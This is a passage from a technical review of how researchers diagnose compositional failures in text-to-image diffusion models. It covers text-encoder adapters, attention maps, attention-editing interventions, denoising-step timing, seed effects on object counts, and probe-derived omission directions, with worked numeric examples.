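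Stronger support comes from *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which ran more than 300 controlled training experiments to find out which design choices improve an image model. Adding more text encoders helped, but on a test of lettering, feeding the model two copies of the same encoder's vectors, each through its own adapter, helped about as much. The second copy raised the score from 0.211 to 0.309, compared with 0.303 for the best single added encoder. A second copy contains no new information, so its gain must come from the extra adapter. Adding a different encoder may help for the same reason, rather than because a single encoder leaves something out.

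A larger adapter on one encoder raised the lettering score further, to 0.414, and the DPG-Bench score from 84.66 to 86.33. Adding two more encoders raised the DPG-Bench score by only 0.14. The information was already in the first encoder's vectors, but the image model needed the adapter to extract it. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) provides further evidence for this, since vectors from only the last layer of large language models gave worse results than T5.

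The larger adapter is a small transformer whose tokens attend to each other, so it can also combine words after the encoder and before the image model. Replacing vectors at the encoder's output could therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same failure than replacing them after the adapter.

Even the length of a prompt can make its information hard for a model to use. One of Zeng and colleagues' models, trained only on long captions, scored 0.17 on GenEval's short prompts. Repeating each prompt 12 times raised the score to 0.49, although repetition adds no information, and having a language model expand the prompts raised it to 0.73. If a failure disappears when the prompt is repeated, the cause is probably a mismatch between the prompt and the training captions, and there is little point searching for a faulty attention head.

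### Testing a single failure

*CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example these tests could apply to. Given the prompt "a blue banana and a green vase", the diffusion transformer Sana drew a yellow banana and a blue vase. Sana's encoder is causal, so information passes only from earlier words to later ones. Because "blue" comes before "vase", the encoder could have put information about "blue" into the vector for "vase".

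An investigator could encode "vase" at the same position in several unrelated sentences, average the resulting vectors, and use the average in place of the vector for "vase" in the original prompt, leaving the other words unchanged. If the vase turns green with most seeds, the encoder had mixed "blue" into "vase". If it stays blue, the image model is probably taking the colour from the word "blue" itself. Removing the context from all the other words as well would make that more certain. A single unrelated sentence may be enough, since Spingarn and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between using one sentence and averaging over many in ten prompts with FLUX.1 schnell.

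The yellow banana needs a separate control prompt, "a blue banana", since it may have nothing to do with the vase.

The investigator should first try stripped vectors on an easy prompt, such as "a green vase", because a model that can't use them at all, like SDXL, will fail whatever caused the original error. For ambiguous words, it is better to choose sentences that all use the intended sense. Otherwise, the average vector for a word like "bat" will blend the animal with the baseball bat in proportion to how often each appears in the sentences.

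## Reading attention maps

Tests on FLUX.1's text encoder suggest that most mistakes in matching colours to objects happen inside the image model. Researchers usually start with attention maps to see what happens there. The map for "sphere", for example, can show whether the sphere had its own area or shared one with the cube.

### From attention weights to a heat map

The standard recipe for condensing thousands of attention matrices into one map is DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, developed for Stable Diffusion 2:

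1. At every denoising step, record the weight that each patch gives to the word in every cross-attention layer and head.
2. Enlarge each grid of weights to the size of the picture. A U-Net works at several resolutions, and the grids from its deepest layers are very coarse.
3. Add up the enlarged grids.

If $\tilde F^{(i,h)}_{t,k}(x,y)$ is the enlarged weight of word $k$ at pixel $(x,y)$ in layer $i$, head $h$ and step $t$, the map is

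$$D_k(x,y) = \sum_{i,h,t} \tilde F^{(i,h)}_{t,k}(x,y)$$

To get an outline from the heat map, DAAM keeps the pixels that reach some fraction $\tau$ of the map's highest value.

Tang and colleagues compared the outlines with ones they had traced by hand, using pictures generated from 100 ordinary captions and 100 captions with shuffled nouns. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. With $\tau = 0.4$, DAAM averaged 60.7 out of 100 on the ordinary captions and 58.3 on the shuffled ones. Marking the whole picture as the object scores about 20, so the maps locate objects fairly well, even in odd scenes.

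Summing over all heads hides the differences between them. In Wang, Fan and Pan's small models, for example, only a few heads place objects. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their relevance to 34 concepts, such as animals and materials. While the model generated 2,100 pictures, they gave each head one example word per concept at every step. The concept that received the most attention got a point for that head.

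Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, built maps from only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. On 100 pictures of single animals, the IoU at $\tau = 0.4$ rose from 75.4 with DAAM to 77.7, while the 30 least relevant heads gave 61.7. The gain is fragile, because the score fell below DAAM's with 20 or 40 heads, and the researchers chose 30 using the same 100 pictures.

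Choosing which attention heads to map can matter more for diagnosing an image than for outlining its objects. Given "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The DAAM map for "mouse" covered both. The map from the animal heads covered only the animal, and the map from the 30 heads most relevant to electronics covered only the device. This is only one image, but it suggests that different heads can respond to different senses of the same word.

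Summing attention maps over steps loses the order of events. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool that keeps the steps separate, so a researcher can see when two words start to compete for the same area of the image.

### Maps for diffusion transformers

In an MM-DiT, patches attend to words and words attend to patches, so each word has two possible maps. Shin and colleagues found that the weights patches give to words locate objects better. A word's attention is split among thousands of patches, so each patch of a large object gets little. Each patch's attention is split separately, so hundreds of patches can all give "cube" a high weight.

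Even these maps can look faint, because image tokens far outnumber text tokens. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a patch that attended equally to every token would give the text only 7.5% of its attention. So a low weight on a word doesn't show that the model ignored it, unless other words in the prompt have much higher weights.

Larger MM-DiTs also have noisier maps. Shin and colleagues ranked the 57 transformer blocks of FLUX.1 dev by how well their maps matched object outlines on 100 prompts, and kept the best five. The very early and late blocks were consistently among the noisiest. Anyone who averages all 57 blocks may mistake this noise for attention leaking into the background.

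Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, developed a different kind of map for FLUX.1 schnell:

1. The researcher lists some concepts, such as "cube", "sphere" and "background", and encodes each with T5.
2. The image model processes these concept vectors alongside the prompt. They collect information from the patches and from each other, but the patches and the prompt ignore them, so the picture stays the same.
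3. In each layer, attention produces an output vector $o_x$ for every patch and $o_c$ for every concept. Their dot products, after a softmax, show how well each patch matches each concept: $\mathrm{softmax}(o_x o_c^{T})$.
4. The final map is an average over layers.

Ordinary maps use only queries and keys. The output vectors also contain the values, so they reflect what attention passed on as well as where it went. Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs, to which they added noise before running them through the model. The table shows the average IoU on two collections, one with a single main object per photograph and one with several:

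| Map | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation, one object | PascalVOC, several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 schnell | 71.0 | 51.4 |
| Attention weights | FLUX.1 schnell | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 11.0 |

The gap is widest with several objects, the case that matters for compositional prompts. But these scores only validate where the maps locate objects. The model didn't generate the photographs, so the test can't show that the word "dog" in a prompt causes a dog to appear somewhere.

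ConceptAttention also works for concepts that aren't in the prompt. In the picture where a zebra became a pedestrian crossing, a researcher could map "crossing" directly. That would show where the image model represents a crossing, but not which word led to it. The list of concepts needs a background option, because the softmax divides every patch among the listed concepts, even if none of them appears in it.

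### Signs of failure

When an object is missing, its word often has weak attention across the whole picture. *A-STAR* (Agarwal, Karanam et al., 2023) tracked the maps for "dog", "beach" and "umbrella" in Stable Diffusion. All three words had strong attention in the first few steps, but the map for "umbrella" was nearly empty by the end, and the picture had no umbrella. Late maps are poor evidence of why an object is missing. Once a patch has become sand, it is unlikely to attend strongly to "umbrella", so the empty map may only be a result of the omission. The step at which the map fades is more informative. In an MM-DiT, the text vectors can also contain a signal that a concept is missing.

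If the maps of two objects cover the same area, the model often draws one of them or a blend. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra" and asked people which objects they could see. When the overlap (IoU) between the two maps was 0.4 or less, both objects were present in 72% to 78% of pictures, depending on how similar the objects were. At 0.6 or more, the rate was 10% to 36%. The maps of similar objects overlapped about twice as much on average as those of dissimilar objects (46.7 against 22.9 out of 100). However, the failure could have caused the overlap, because if the picture contains only a zebra, the zebra may be the best match for "giraffe" too. Overlap in the early steps, before either animal has formed, is better evidence that competition caused the failure.

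When an object has the wrong colour, one can check whether an adjective's map lies on the wrong object. This is harder to judge because adjectives' maps spread widely even in successful pictures. In the captions Tang and colleagues analysed, about 38% of an adjective's map lay outside its noun's map. The effect also appeared in the pictures, where changing "rusty" to "wooden" in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" made the shed wooden too.

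It therefore helps to measure how an adjective's attention divides between the objects. Chen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026), in *CoBind*, define a suitable score. Let $A_a(u)$ be the attention to adjective $a$ at position $u$, and let $M_e(u)$ run from 0 outside object $e$ to 1 inside it:

$$s(a,e) = \frac{\sum_u A_a(u)\,M_e(u)}{\sum_u A_a(u)}$$

If "red" scores 0.3 on the cube and 0.6 on the sphere, that suggests misbinding. But a large sphere would collect more attention from any word, so "blue" should be measured the same way for comparison. CoBind also uses the score to steer generation, but its reported gains aren't usable evidence because the paper contains both full tables of results and a statement that the improvements will follow once the experiments are complete.

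### Calculating overlap on a small grid

Agarwal and colleagues measure the overlap between two maps $A$ and $B$ without first turning them into outlines:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\min(A_{ij},B_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(A_{ij}+B_{ij})}$$

Identical maps score 0.5 and fully separate maps score 0. Suppose a picture has 4 by 4 patches, and these are the weights for "cube" and "sphere", in tenths:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}4&4&1&0\\4&4&1&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&2&3&1\\0&2&3&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

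In each of the top two rows, the smaller weights are 0, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 3. Together the two rows give a numerator of 6. The two maps sum to 18 and 12, so the overlap is 6/30 = 0.2.

If the weights for "sphere" were one column further left, its top two rows would both be 2, 3, 1, 0, and none of its weights would exceed the weight for "cube" at the same patch. The numerator would then be 12 and the overlap 0.4, the highest possible with these totals.

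DAAM's outlines show a similar pattern. With $\tau = 0.4$, each word's outline contains four patches. In the first case, the outlines share two of the six patches they cover, an IoU of 0.33. In the second, they coincide, and the IoU is 1.

The two measures can disagree when one word receives little attention. If the weights for "sphere" in the second case were ten times smaller, the IoU would still be 1, because DAAM's threshold depends on each map's own maximum. The A-STAR score would fall to 1.2/19.2, or about 0.06, which looks like good separation even though the sphere has no area of its own. A researcher should report each word's total attention along with the overlap.

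### Changing attention to test the reading

If overlapping maps cause omissions, separating them should bring the missing object back. Several methods from 2023 apply this principle to Stable Diffusion. Attend-and-Excite, by Chefer and colleagues, strengthens attention to the object that has the least. A-STAR reduces the overlap between objects' maps and also penalises any loss of the area a word's map covered at the previous step. SynGen parses the prompt to find which words modify which nouns, then aligns each noun's map with those of its modifiers.

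These methods don't edit the attention weights directly. They calculate a loss $\mathcal{L}$ from the maps and adjust the latent to reduce it:

$$z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}$$

Agarwal and colleagues give an example with a prompt for a bear and a turtle. Attend-and-Excite still left the attention maps overlapping, while A-STAR recovered both animals. This supports the overlap explanation, but changing the latent changes everything the model computes afterwards, so the picture might have improved for another reason.

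Methods of this type also transfer poorly to transformers. *Towards Transformer-Based Aligned Generation with Self-Coherence Guidance* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, Divide & Bind and CONFORM. In Stable Diffusion, they raised a text-similarity score from 0.771 to 0.803 and 0.824. In PixArt-α, one left the score at 0.807 and the other raised it to 0.814. PixArt-α had less room to improve, but the researchers also found that it spreads information about a word more evenly over its layers, which makes it harder to choose which maps to optimise.

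DeLeaker is a more direct test because it changes the attention scores themselves. Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *DeLeaker*, developed it for FLUX.1 dev and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It targets leakage between similar things, such as a horse with a cow's ears. The early attention maps show which patches belong to each animal. DeLeaker then makes three changes:

- It stops each animal's patches from attending to the other animal's word.
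- It blocks the strongest attention between the two animals' patches.
- It strengthens the link between each animal's word and that animal's own patches.

The researchers tested DeLeaker on 840 pictures of animal pairs that people had confirmed to contain leakage. An automatic grader judged that DeLeaker improved 56% of them and made 19% worse. Adding a description of each animal to the prompt improved 47% and made 28% worse. In a smaller study, people judged 68% of DeLeaker's pictures to be better. Every picture in the test already had leakage, so almost any change could improve some of them. Generating new pictures from the same prompts with different seeds would give a useful baseline.

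The separate parts of the method are more useful for diagnosis than the total. This table compares how often each version produced a major improvement, with the full method set to 1:

| Changes to attention | Major improvements |
|---|---|
| Strengthen each animal's own word only | 0.90 |
| Block the other animal's word only | 0.54 |
| Block attention between the animals' patches only | 0.26 |
| Full method, also blocking attention between the animals' words | 0.91 |

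Ventura and colleagues conclude that leakage comes mainly from faulty alignment between text and image. The second row supports this, since removing the other animal's word reduces leakage. The first row is weaker evidence about the cause, because a stronger "horse" signal could suppress cow features regardless of how they leaked in.

The last row seems to conflict with a result in *3DIS-FLUX* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Their system also controls attention in FLUX, and it depends heavily on stopping one object's text tokens from attending to another's. Removing this restriction lowered the share of objects with the right position and attributes from 62.9% to 46.6%, barely above the 45.1% with no attention control. In one example, the tokens of "green parking meter" could attend to those of "black car", and the parking meter came out mostly black.

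A difference in set-up may explain this. Zhou and colleagues gave the model a depth map and a box for each object, and encoded each object's description separately, so the descriptions could mix only inside the image model. With an ordinary prompt, T5 processes all the words together before they reach the image model. Shin and colleagues also found that text tokens in MM-DiTs mostly attend to themselves, which leaves less for a block to remove. The 3DIS-FLUX result shows that joint attention can mix up the descriptions of two objects, but not that it often does so with ordinary prompts.

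Researchers can similarly test the roles of individual heads. Park and colleagues (2024) multiplied the attention maps of selected heads by −2. A copper object lost its copper look once they had altered the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had altered 71. They also corrected wrong word senses by strengthening the heads for the intended concept and weakening those for the unintended one, which reduced the error rate on prompts with ambiguous words from 63.0% to 15.9%. The word's vector therefore probably still contained the intended sense, even when the picture showed the other one.

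### What attention weights leave out

A high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the effect also depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies. Suppose a patch gives 0.8 of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to a token whose value vector has length 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long even though the second token gets a quarter as much attention. Later layers can amplify or cancel either contribution.

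A vector's content may also differ from what its word suggests. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* traces misplaced attributes to the end-of-text marker, whose vector mixes attributes from the whole prompt. If red reaches the sphere through that marker, the map for "red" can look normal.

One reply is to use gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. Tang and colleagues rejected this approach for DAAM because it would need a backward pass for every pixel across all the steps. A diagnosis can use the gradient of just one number, such as how red the sphere's area is in the model's current estimate of the finished picture. But gradients don't always give better maps. In the single-object photograph test by Helbling and colleagues, raw attention in CLIP's image encoder scored 46.4. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients,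 scored 40.8, while a method that combines gradients with relevance scores reached 62.0.

Another reply is to include the values in the map, as ConceptAttention did to improve on attention weights. Comparing patches and concepts by value vectors alone scored less than 30 on the single-object photographs, so the improvement comes from combining the values with the weights. This answers part of the objection, but a map can match an object's outline perfectly without showing what caused the object to appear.

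The outline in an attention map is enough for many purposes. DeLeaker uses maps to select the patches to edit. Maps can also show which of a hundred seeds have overlapping objects, or narrow down the steps and heads worth testing. Showing that attention caused a particular failure requires an intervention.

Suppose the sphere in "a red cube and a blue sphere" comes out red, and the attention map for "red" covers it. The researcher can rerun the same seeds and stop the sphere's patches from attending to "red" during the early steps. As a control, a second set of runs can block a different word that receives about as much attention from those patches. If the sphere turns blue only when "red" is blocked, the colour came directly from that word. If it stays red, the next possible sources to test are the end-of-text marker, the vector at "sphere" and the cube's patches.

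## Following a missing concept through the denoising steps

When an object is missing from a picture, its attention map usually fades at some step, but the map doesn't show whether the object had begun to form by then. An investigator can check this by decoding the model's running estimate of the finished picture at every step, which shows whether the object never appeared or appeared and then turned into something else.

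### Decoding the estimate

In a flow-matching model, the estimate is $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t \cdot v$. The model computes $v$ anyway, so the only extra cost is one pass through the VAE per step. Older diffusion models predict the noise $\epsilon$ instead of the velocity. For these, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, use the equivalent formula

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

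where $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from nearly 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean latent.

Early estimates are blurry because training minimises squared error, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average. Each estimate is therefore roughly the average of all the clean pictures that fit the prompt and the current latent. If the sphere could still end up on the left or on the right, the average contains two faint smudges. An object that is absent from an early estimate may not have a fixed place yet.

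To measure how misleading early estimates can be, Baek and colleagues had automatic graders look for the requested objects in FLUX.1 dev's estimates and compared the results with the finished pictures. The two agreed only 41% of the time in the early steps, but 96.5% in the intermediate steps and 100% in the late ones. Early estimates look empty in nearly every run, so they mostly match the finished picture when the object ends up missing. The 41% figure therefore doesn't mean that they predict the opposite of what happens.

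Wang, Huang and colleagues' system, AnchorSteer, uses the estimate to make repairs. At regular intervals, a vision-language model inspects the decoded estimate and lists what is missing and what doesn't belong. The system then adds some noise back while steering away from the unwanted content, and denoises again with the missing content added to the prompt. If the vision-language model checks too early, it will list almost everything as missing.

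*DiTailed* (2026) found that in image editors built on flow models, by contrast, the estimate is already fairly similar to the final picture at the first step. This is expected because the source photograph supplies most of the layout. The requested change may cover only a small part of the picture, so the estimate can resemble the final picture even if the change has not yet appeared. It is therefore better to compare just the edited area.

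### Why layout comes before texture

*Realiz3D* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which confirm that coarse structure comes before fine detail. The encoder's text vectors are the same at every step, as *PG-MAP* (2026) points out, so they don't cause this order.

The order follows from how noise hides a picture. Coarse patterns, such as a dark shape against a bright sky, account for most of the variation in a natural picture, while fine patterns such as fur are much weaker. The noise is equally strong at every scale. In a partly noisy latent, a pattern of strength $a$ has strength $(1-t)a$ against noise of strength $t$, so the two are equal when

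$$t = \frac{a}{1+a}$$

A coarse pattern with $a = 10$ rises above the noise once $t$ falls below 0.91, while a fine one with $a = 0.5$ does so only below 0.33. Between these two values, the network is trained on latents in which the layout is visible but the texture isn't, so it learns to keep the existing layout and build on it. During generation, it does the same with whatever coarse structure the first steps have produced, even if that structure has no room for a second object.

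"Early" can mean an early step or a high noise level, and many models space their steps unevenly. In Baek and colleagues' 30-step runs of FLUX.1 dev, the noise level $t$ was 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.78 after 15, so the first half of the steps covered about a fifth of the noise range. A report on a failure should therefore give $t$ as well as the step number.

To find out when a word matters, an investigator can change the prompt for just a few steps. Yue and Vance (2026) did this with number words in *Same Layout, Different Count*. They started from a fixed noise and prompt, switched to a different number during one short window (five of 40 steps in most runs), and counted the objects in the result. As a control, they wrote the original number in digits during the same window. In all three models they timed, number words had their effect in the first steps. The same test would work for a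 missing sphere. In a seed where the sphere does appear, the investigator can delete "and a blue sphere" from the prompt for one window at a time and see which deletion removes it.

### Seeds that favour certain layouts

If the first steps fix the layout, the starting noise should influence which prompts succeed. Li, Le and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and PixArt-α in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (2024). When they averaged over many objects and backgrounds, each seed had its own areas where objects tended to form. One seed usually placed two objects side by side along a diagonal, and 14 of its 16 pictures were correct. Another often squeezed the objects into a small area, and 3 of its 16 were correct.

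In a larger test, Stable Diffusion generated 480 pictures per seed from prompts for four objects. The best of five seeds produced the right number 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. On new kinds of object, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%, so the advantage wasn't specific to the original objects. Certain layouts suit certain prompts. For example, a two-by-two grid suits four objects, and a vertical arrangement suits "on top of".

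Choosing good seeds has a limited benefit, however. When Li and colleagues used the three best of 100 seeds for each number of objects, Stable Diffusion's average accuracy on prompts for two to six objects rose from 37.5% to 43.0%. Accuracy rose most for three objects, from 43.3% to 62.5%, and fell slightly for two.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, went further and argued that the starting noise largely determines the number of objects. When they asked for 30 to 50 objects, each starting noise tended to produce particular counts, and half the pictures clustered around these. But they used a version of FLUX.1 dev that they had fine-tuned on synthetic pictures of objects pasted onto grey backgrounds.

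Yue and Vance found something different in models without such fine-tuning. They kept the noise fixed in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and made one change at a time. The table shows how much of the layout survived and how much the count changed. They measured layout as the correlation between small greyscale versions of the two pictures, and the change in count on a logarithmic scale, where 0.5 means a factor of about 1.65.

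| Change | Layout kept, large numbers | Change in count, 2 to 8 requested | Change in count, 12 to 30 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| A new seed | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| The same number in digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photograph" instead of "photo" | not given | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| New fine-scale noise only | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

For small numbers, the number in the prompt clearly controls the count. Past about ten, the noise still fixes the layout, but the count changes almost as much when "photo" becomes "photograph" as when the number changes. Whether a larger number gives more or fewer objects is also nearly random. For requests of 12 to 25, the larger number gave more objects in 57% of the pairs whose counts differed, where 50% would mean no effect. The figure was 47% for FLUX.1 dev, but 73% for FLUX.2 klein and 78% for Qwen-Image, whose counts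 still loosely followed the number requested.

The "photograph" row matters for any experiment that changes a prompt or a vector and keeps the seed. A different picture is evidence of the changed word's effect only if an irrelevant change of wording alters the picture less.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can draw large numbers of objects when the layout doesn't have to come from the prompt. Yue and Vance started it from a noisy picture of the object repeated in a grid, and people found the requested count in 59% of the results, compared with 4% when the number was only in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3% on their synthetic test by building a layout into the noise. The obstacle is evidently turning the number word into a layout, rather than drawing that many objects.

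### A signal for the missing object

Estimates show when an object fails to form, but not whether anything inside the model encodes its absence. Since text tokens in an MM-DiT attend to the picture, the vector at the "car" token could depend on whether the picture contains a car. Baek and colleagues tested this with probes in FLUX.1 dev.

The researchers generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book". They recorded the key vector of each object's word at each step in each of the model's 1,368 attention heads. An object detector and a question-answering model then checked the finished picture, and the researchers kept only the cases where the two agreed. They used equal numbers of present and missing examples for every kind of object, so that a probe could not score well just by learning that some objects, such as toasters, often go missing. This left 822 examples covering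 71 objects, and they held back 168 of those examples for validation.

The low agreement in the early steps creates a labelling problem. If a car appears in the finished picture, its early vectors get the label "present", even though there was no car yet. Training on those examples would teach the probe to report a car where there is none. Baek and colleagues therefore trained their final probes on the intermediate steps, leaving out the late steps as well because probes were less accurate there.

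The best head predicted whether the object would be missing with 91% accuracy, and 300 heads exceeded 80%. The 91% is probably slightly high because it is the best of 1,368 results on a small validation set, but chance can't explain 300 heads above 80%. Probes in the early layers barely beat guessing. If T5 had already marked certain objects as likely to go missing, those layers should have contained the information too, so the signal seems to come from the image through joint attention. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the researchers found a weaker signal in the T5 tokens and almost none in the CLIP tokens.

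The probes' output also tracked the estimated image across the denoising steps. At first, it indicated that nearly every object was absent. In the car and book example, it began to shift for the book at the fourth step and for the car at the fifth, just as each became visible in the estimate.

### Adding the omission direction

Baek and colleagues then used the signal to change the picture. For each head, they subtracted the average key vector of present objects ($y=1$) from that of missing ones ($y=0$) and scaled the result to length 1:

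$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[k \mid y=0] - \mathbb{E}[k \mid y=1], \qquad \theta = \frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

During generation, they added this direction to the key of each object's word:

$$k \leftarrow k + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the keys along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the average keys were (1, 3) for missing objects and (4, −1) for present ones, $\delta$ would be (−3, 4), with length 5, and $\theta$ would be (−0.6, 0.8). With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 5$, the value they chose for FLUX.1 dev, every key would move by (−1.5, 2). This makes the word's key more like that of a missing object, whether or not the object is present.

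They applied the change in the 300 best heads for the first 15 of 30 steps. The table shows the share of pictures that contained every requested object, along with two controls:

| Direction added | Two objects | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Omission | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
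| Opposite | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The scores for five and six objects are the same, although six should be harder, so differences of a few points probably mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved less, from 0.82 to 0.89 for two objects and from 0.24 to 0.35 for six. The method also helped with neglected attributes when the researchers changed the adjectives' keys. FLUX.1 dev's score for shapes on T2I-CompBench rose from 0.50 to 0.58, but its score for colours hardly changed.

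Changing the keys in just the first five steps raised the two-object score from 0.82 to 0.88, and continuing beyond step 15 added nothing. Changing them only in the intermediate steps raised the score to just 0.83. The direction comes from the intermediate steps, where the signal is easiest to read, but it works mainly in the early steps, before the objects are visible.

### Awareness of the omission, or a stronger word?

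Baek and colleagues' omission direction changes the word's key, so it may just make patches attend more to "car". That can be effective, as DeLeaker got most of its improvement from strengthening each animal's own word. This explanation is simpler than Baek and colleagues' own, which is that their method increases the model's awareness that something is missing and so leads it to draw the object.

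The random direction supports the simpler explanation. It accounts for 12 of the 22 points gained with six objects, even though it contains no information about omission. This may be because, with softmax, a random change to a key can increase a word's average attention weight. Suppose the change raises the word's score by 1 at half the patches and lowers it by 1 at the others. Its weight is multiplied by about 2.72 at the first group and 0.37 at the second. If the word started with a small, equal share of attention at every patch, its average weight would rise by about half.

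In another test, the researchers regenerated 100 pictures that had missing objects. Adding the direction to a missing object's word brought the object back in 70% of cases, compared with 14% when they added it to the words of the objects already present. This rules out the idea that the direction improves pictures in general. The result is consistent with both awareness and a stronger word, because both explanations predict that the direction must be added to the right word. Both also fit the method's main side effect, extra copies of an object.

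The awareness account also has to explain why, in an ordinary run, the signal stays strong when an object is missing but the object doesn't appear. If the model does use the signal to fill gaps, the natural signal is often too weak or comes too late.

One further experiment could increase the attention to the missing word directly, by the same total amount as the omission direction does. If that restored as many objects, word strength would be enough to explain the effect. Another could hold each key's component along $\theta$ at its average value, so that it no longer varied with the picture. If omissions then became more common, that would show that the model normally makes some use of the signal. The evidence so far shows that the text vectors vary with whether an object is present and that the direction is good at restoring missing objects, but it does not show that the model is aware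 of omissions.

### Rare combinations that spacing brings out

Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of missing concept in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*. The models they examined can draw a child riding a swing but struggle with a carrot riding one. They suspected that the text vectors contain the necessary information but lie too close together for the model to distinguish them.

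Their method, ToRA, spreads the vectors out before every joint-attention block, without any training. Let $\bar e$ be the average of the prompt's token vectors and $u$ the difference between one token's vector and that average. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the basic operation is

$$e = \bar e + u \quad\longrightarrow\quad \hat e = \bar e + \sigma u$$

with $\sigma$ above 1. The full method stretches only the directions in which the vectors differ most, by a factor of 1.3. At 1.9 or more, the pictures turned into noise or had nothing to do with the prompt.

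On RareBench, a set of prompts for unusual combinations, 23 people rated from 0 to 100 how well pictures matched their prompts. For single objects with an unusual property, the average rating rose from 33 to 85 with Stable Diffusion 3 and from 65 to 83 with FLUX.1 dev. For unusual relations between objects, it rose from 45 to 62 with Stable Diffusion 3 and from 52 to 70 with FLUX.1 dev. FLUX.1 schnell didn't improve on the complex prompts with several objects. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 3's attribute-binding score rose from 0.36 to 0.61, but FLUX.1 dev's score for colouring single objects fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

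ToRA adds no words and changes no weights, so the information behind these gains must already have been in the model. However, the vectors may not encode the combination itself. They may contain only "carrot", "riding" and "swing" as separate words, which the image model combines once they are easier to tell apart. Applying ToRA to the context-free vectors that Spingarn and colleagues used could distinguish these possibilities. Stretching may also strengthen some words, so ToRA needs the same attention control as the omission direction.

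A missing combination doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. If spreading the vectors makes the carrot on its swing appear, the investigator knows the model can draw it.

Spreading the text vectors backfires on some seeds. The effect depends on the seed because the vectors change with the picture. Kang and colleagues compared the vectors with a "semantic vector" $s$, the difference between the encodings of the prompt and an empty prompt. In about 75% of 500 seeds, spreading moved the text vectors closer to the direction of $s$. In the rest, it moved them away from that direction, and the rare element often failed to appear.

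Stretching helps when the prompt's meaning lies in what distinguishes the tokens and hurts when it lies in what they share. For example, let $\bar e = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$, so that $e = (1, 1)$ and, with $\sigma = 1.3$, $\hat e = (1, 1.3)$. Stretching raises the cosine similarity with $s$ from 0.71 to 0.79 if $s$ points along $u$, but lowers it to 0.61 if $s$ points along $\bar e$.

Across 50 prompts with 100 seeds each, pictures averaged a CLIP score of 0.45 when the similarity rose and 0.16 when it fell. Some of the low-scoring seeds might have failed without ToRA too, so the gap may overstate the harm. To limit the damage, ToRA also rotates one of the weaker directions towards $s$.

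### Lettering that changes the rest of the scene

The timing of the steps also helps explain how lettering can change the scene around it. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (October 2026) includes a prompt for a bus station with a large sign that reads "A brown leather suitcase by the door." The resulting picture also contains a suitcase.

To measure such leakage, Li, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University chose 60 visual changes, such as adding a dog or giving the whole picture a watercolour style. They put each change into the lettering requested by six prompts that didn't otherwise ask for it. After generation, they covered the lettering so that the grader, a vision-language model, couldn't read it. The grader then scored whether the change was visible in the rest of the picture from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counted as leakage. Humans agreed with 97% of the leaks the grader reported,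 and it found 82% of the leaks they identified.

| Model | Average score | Changes that leaked in at least one of six pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.669 | 98.3% |

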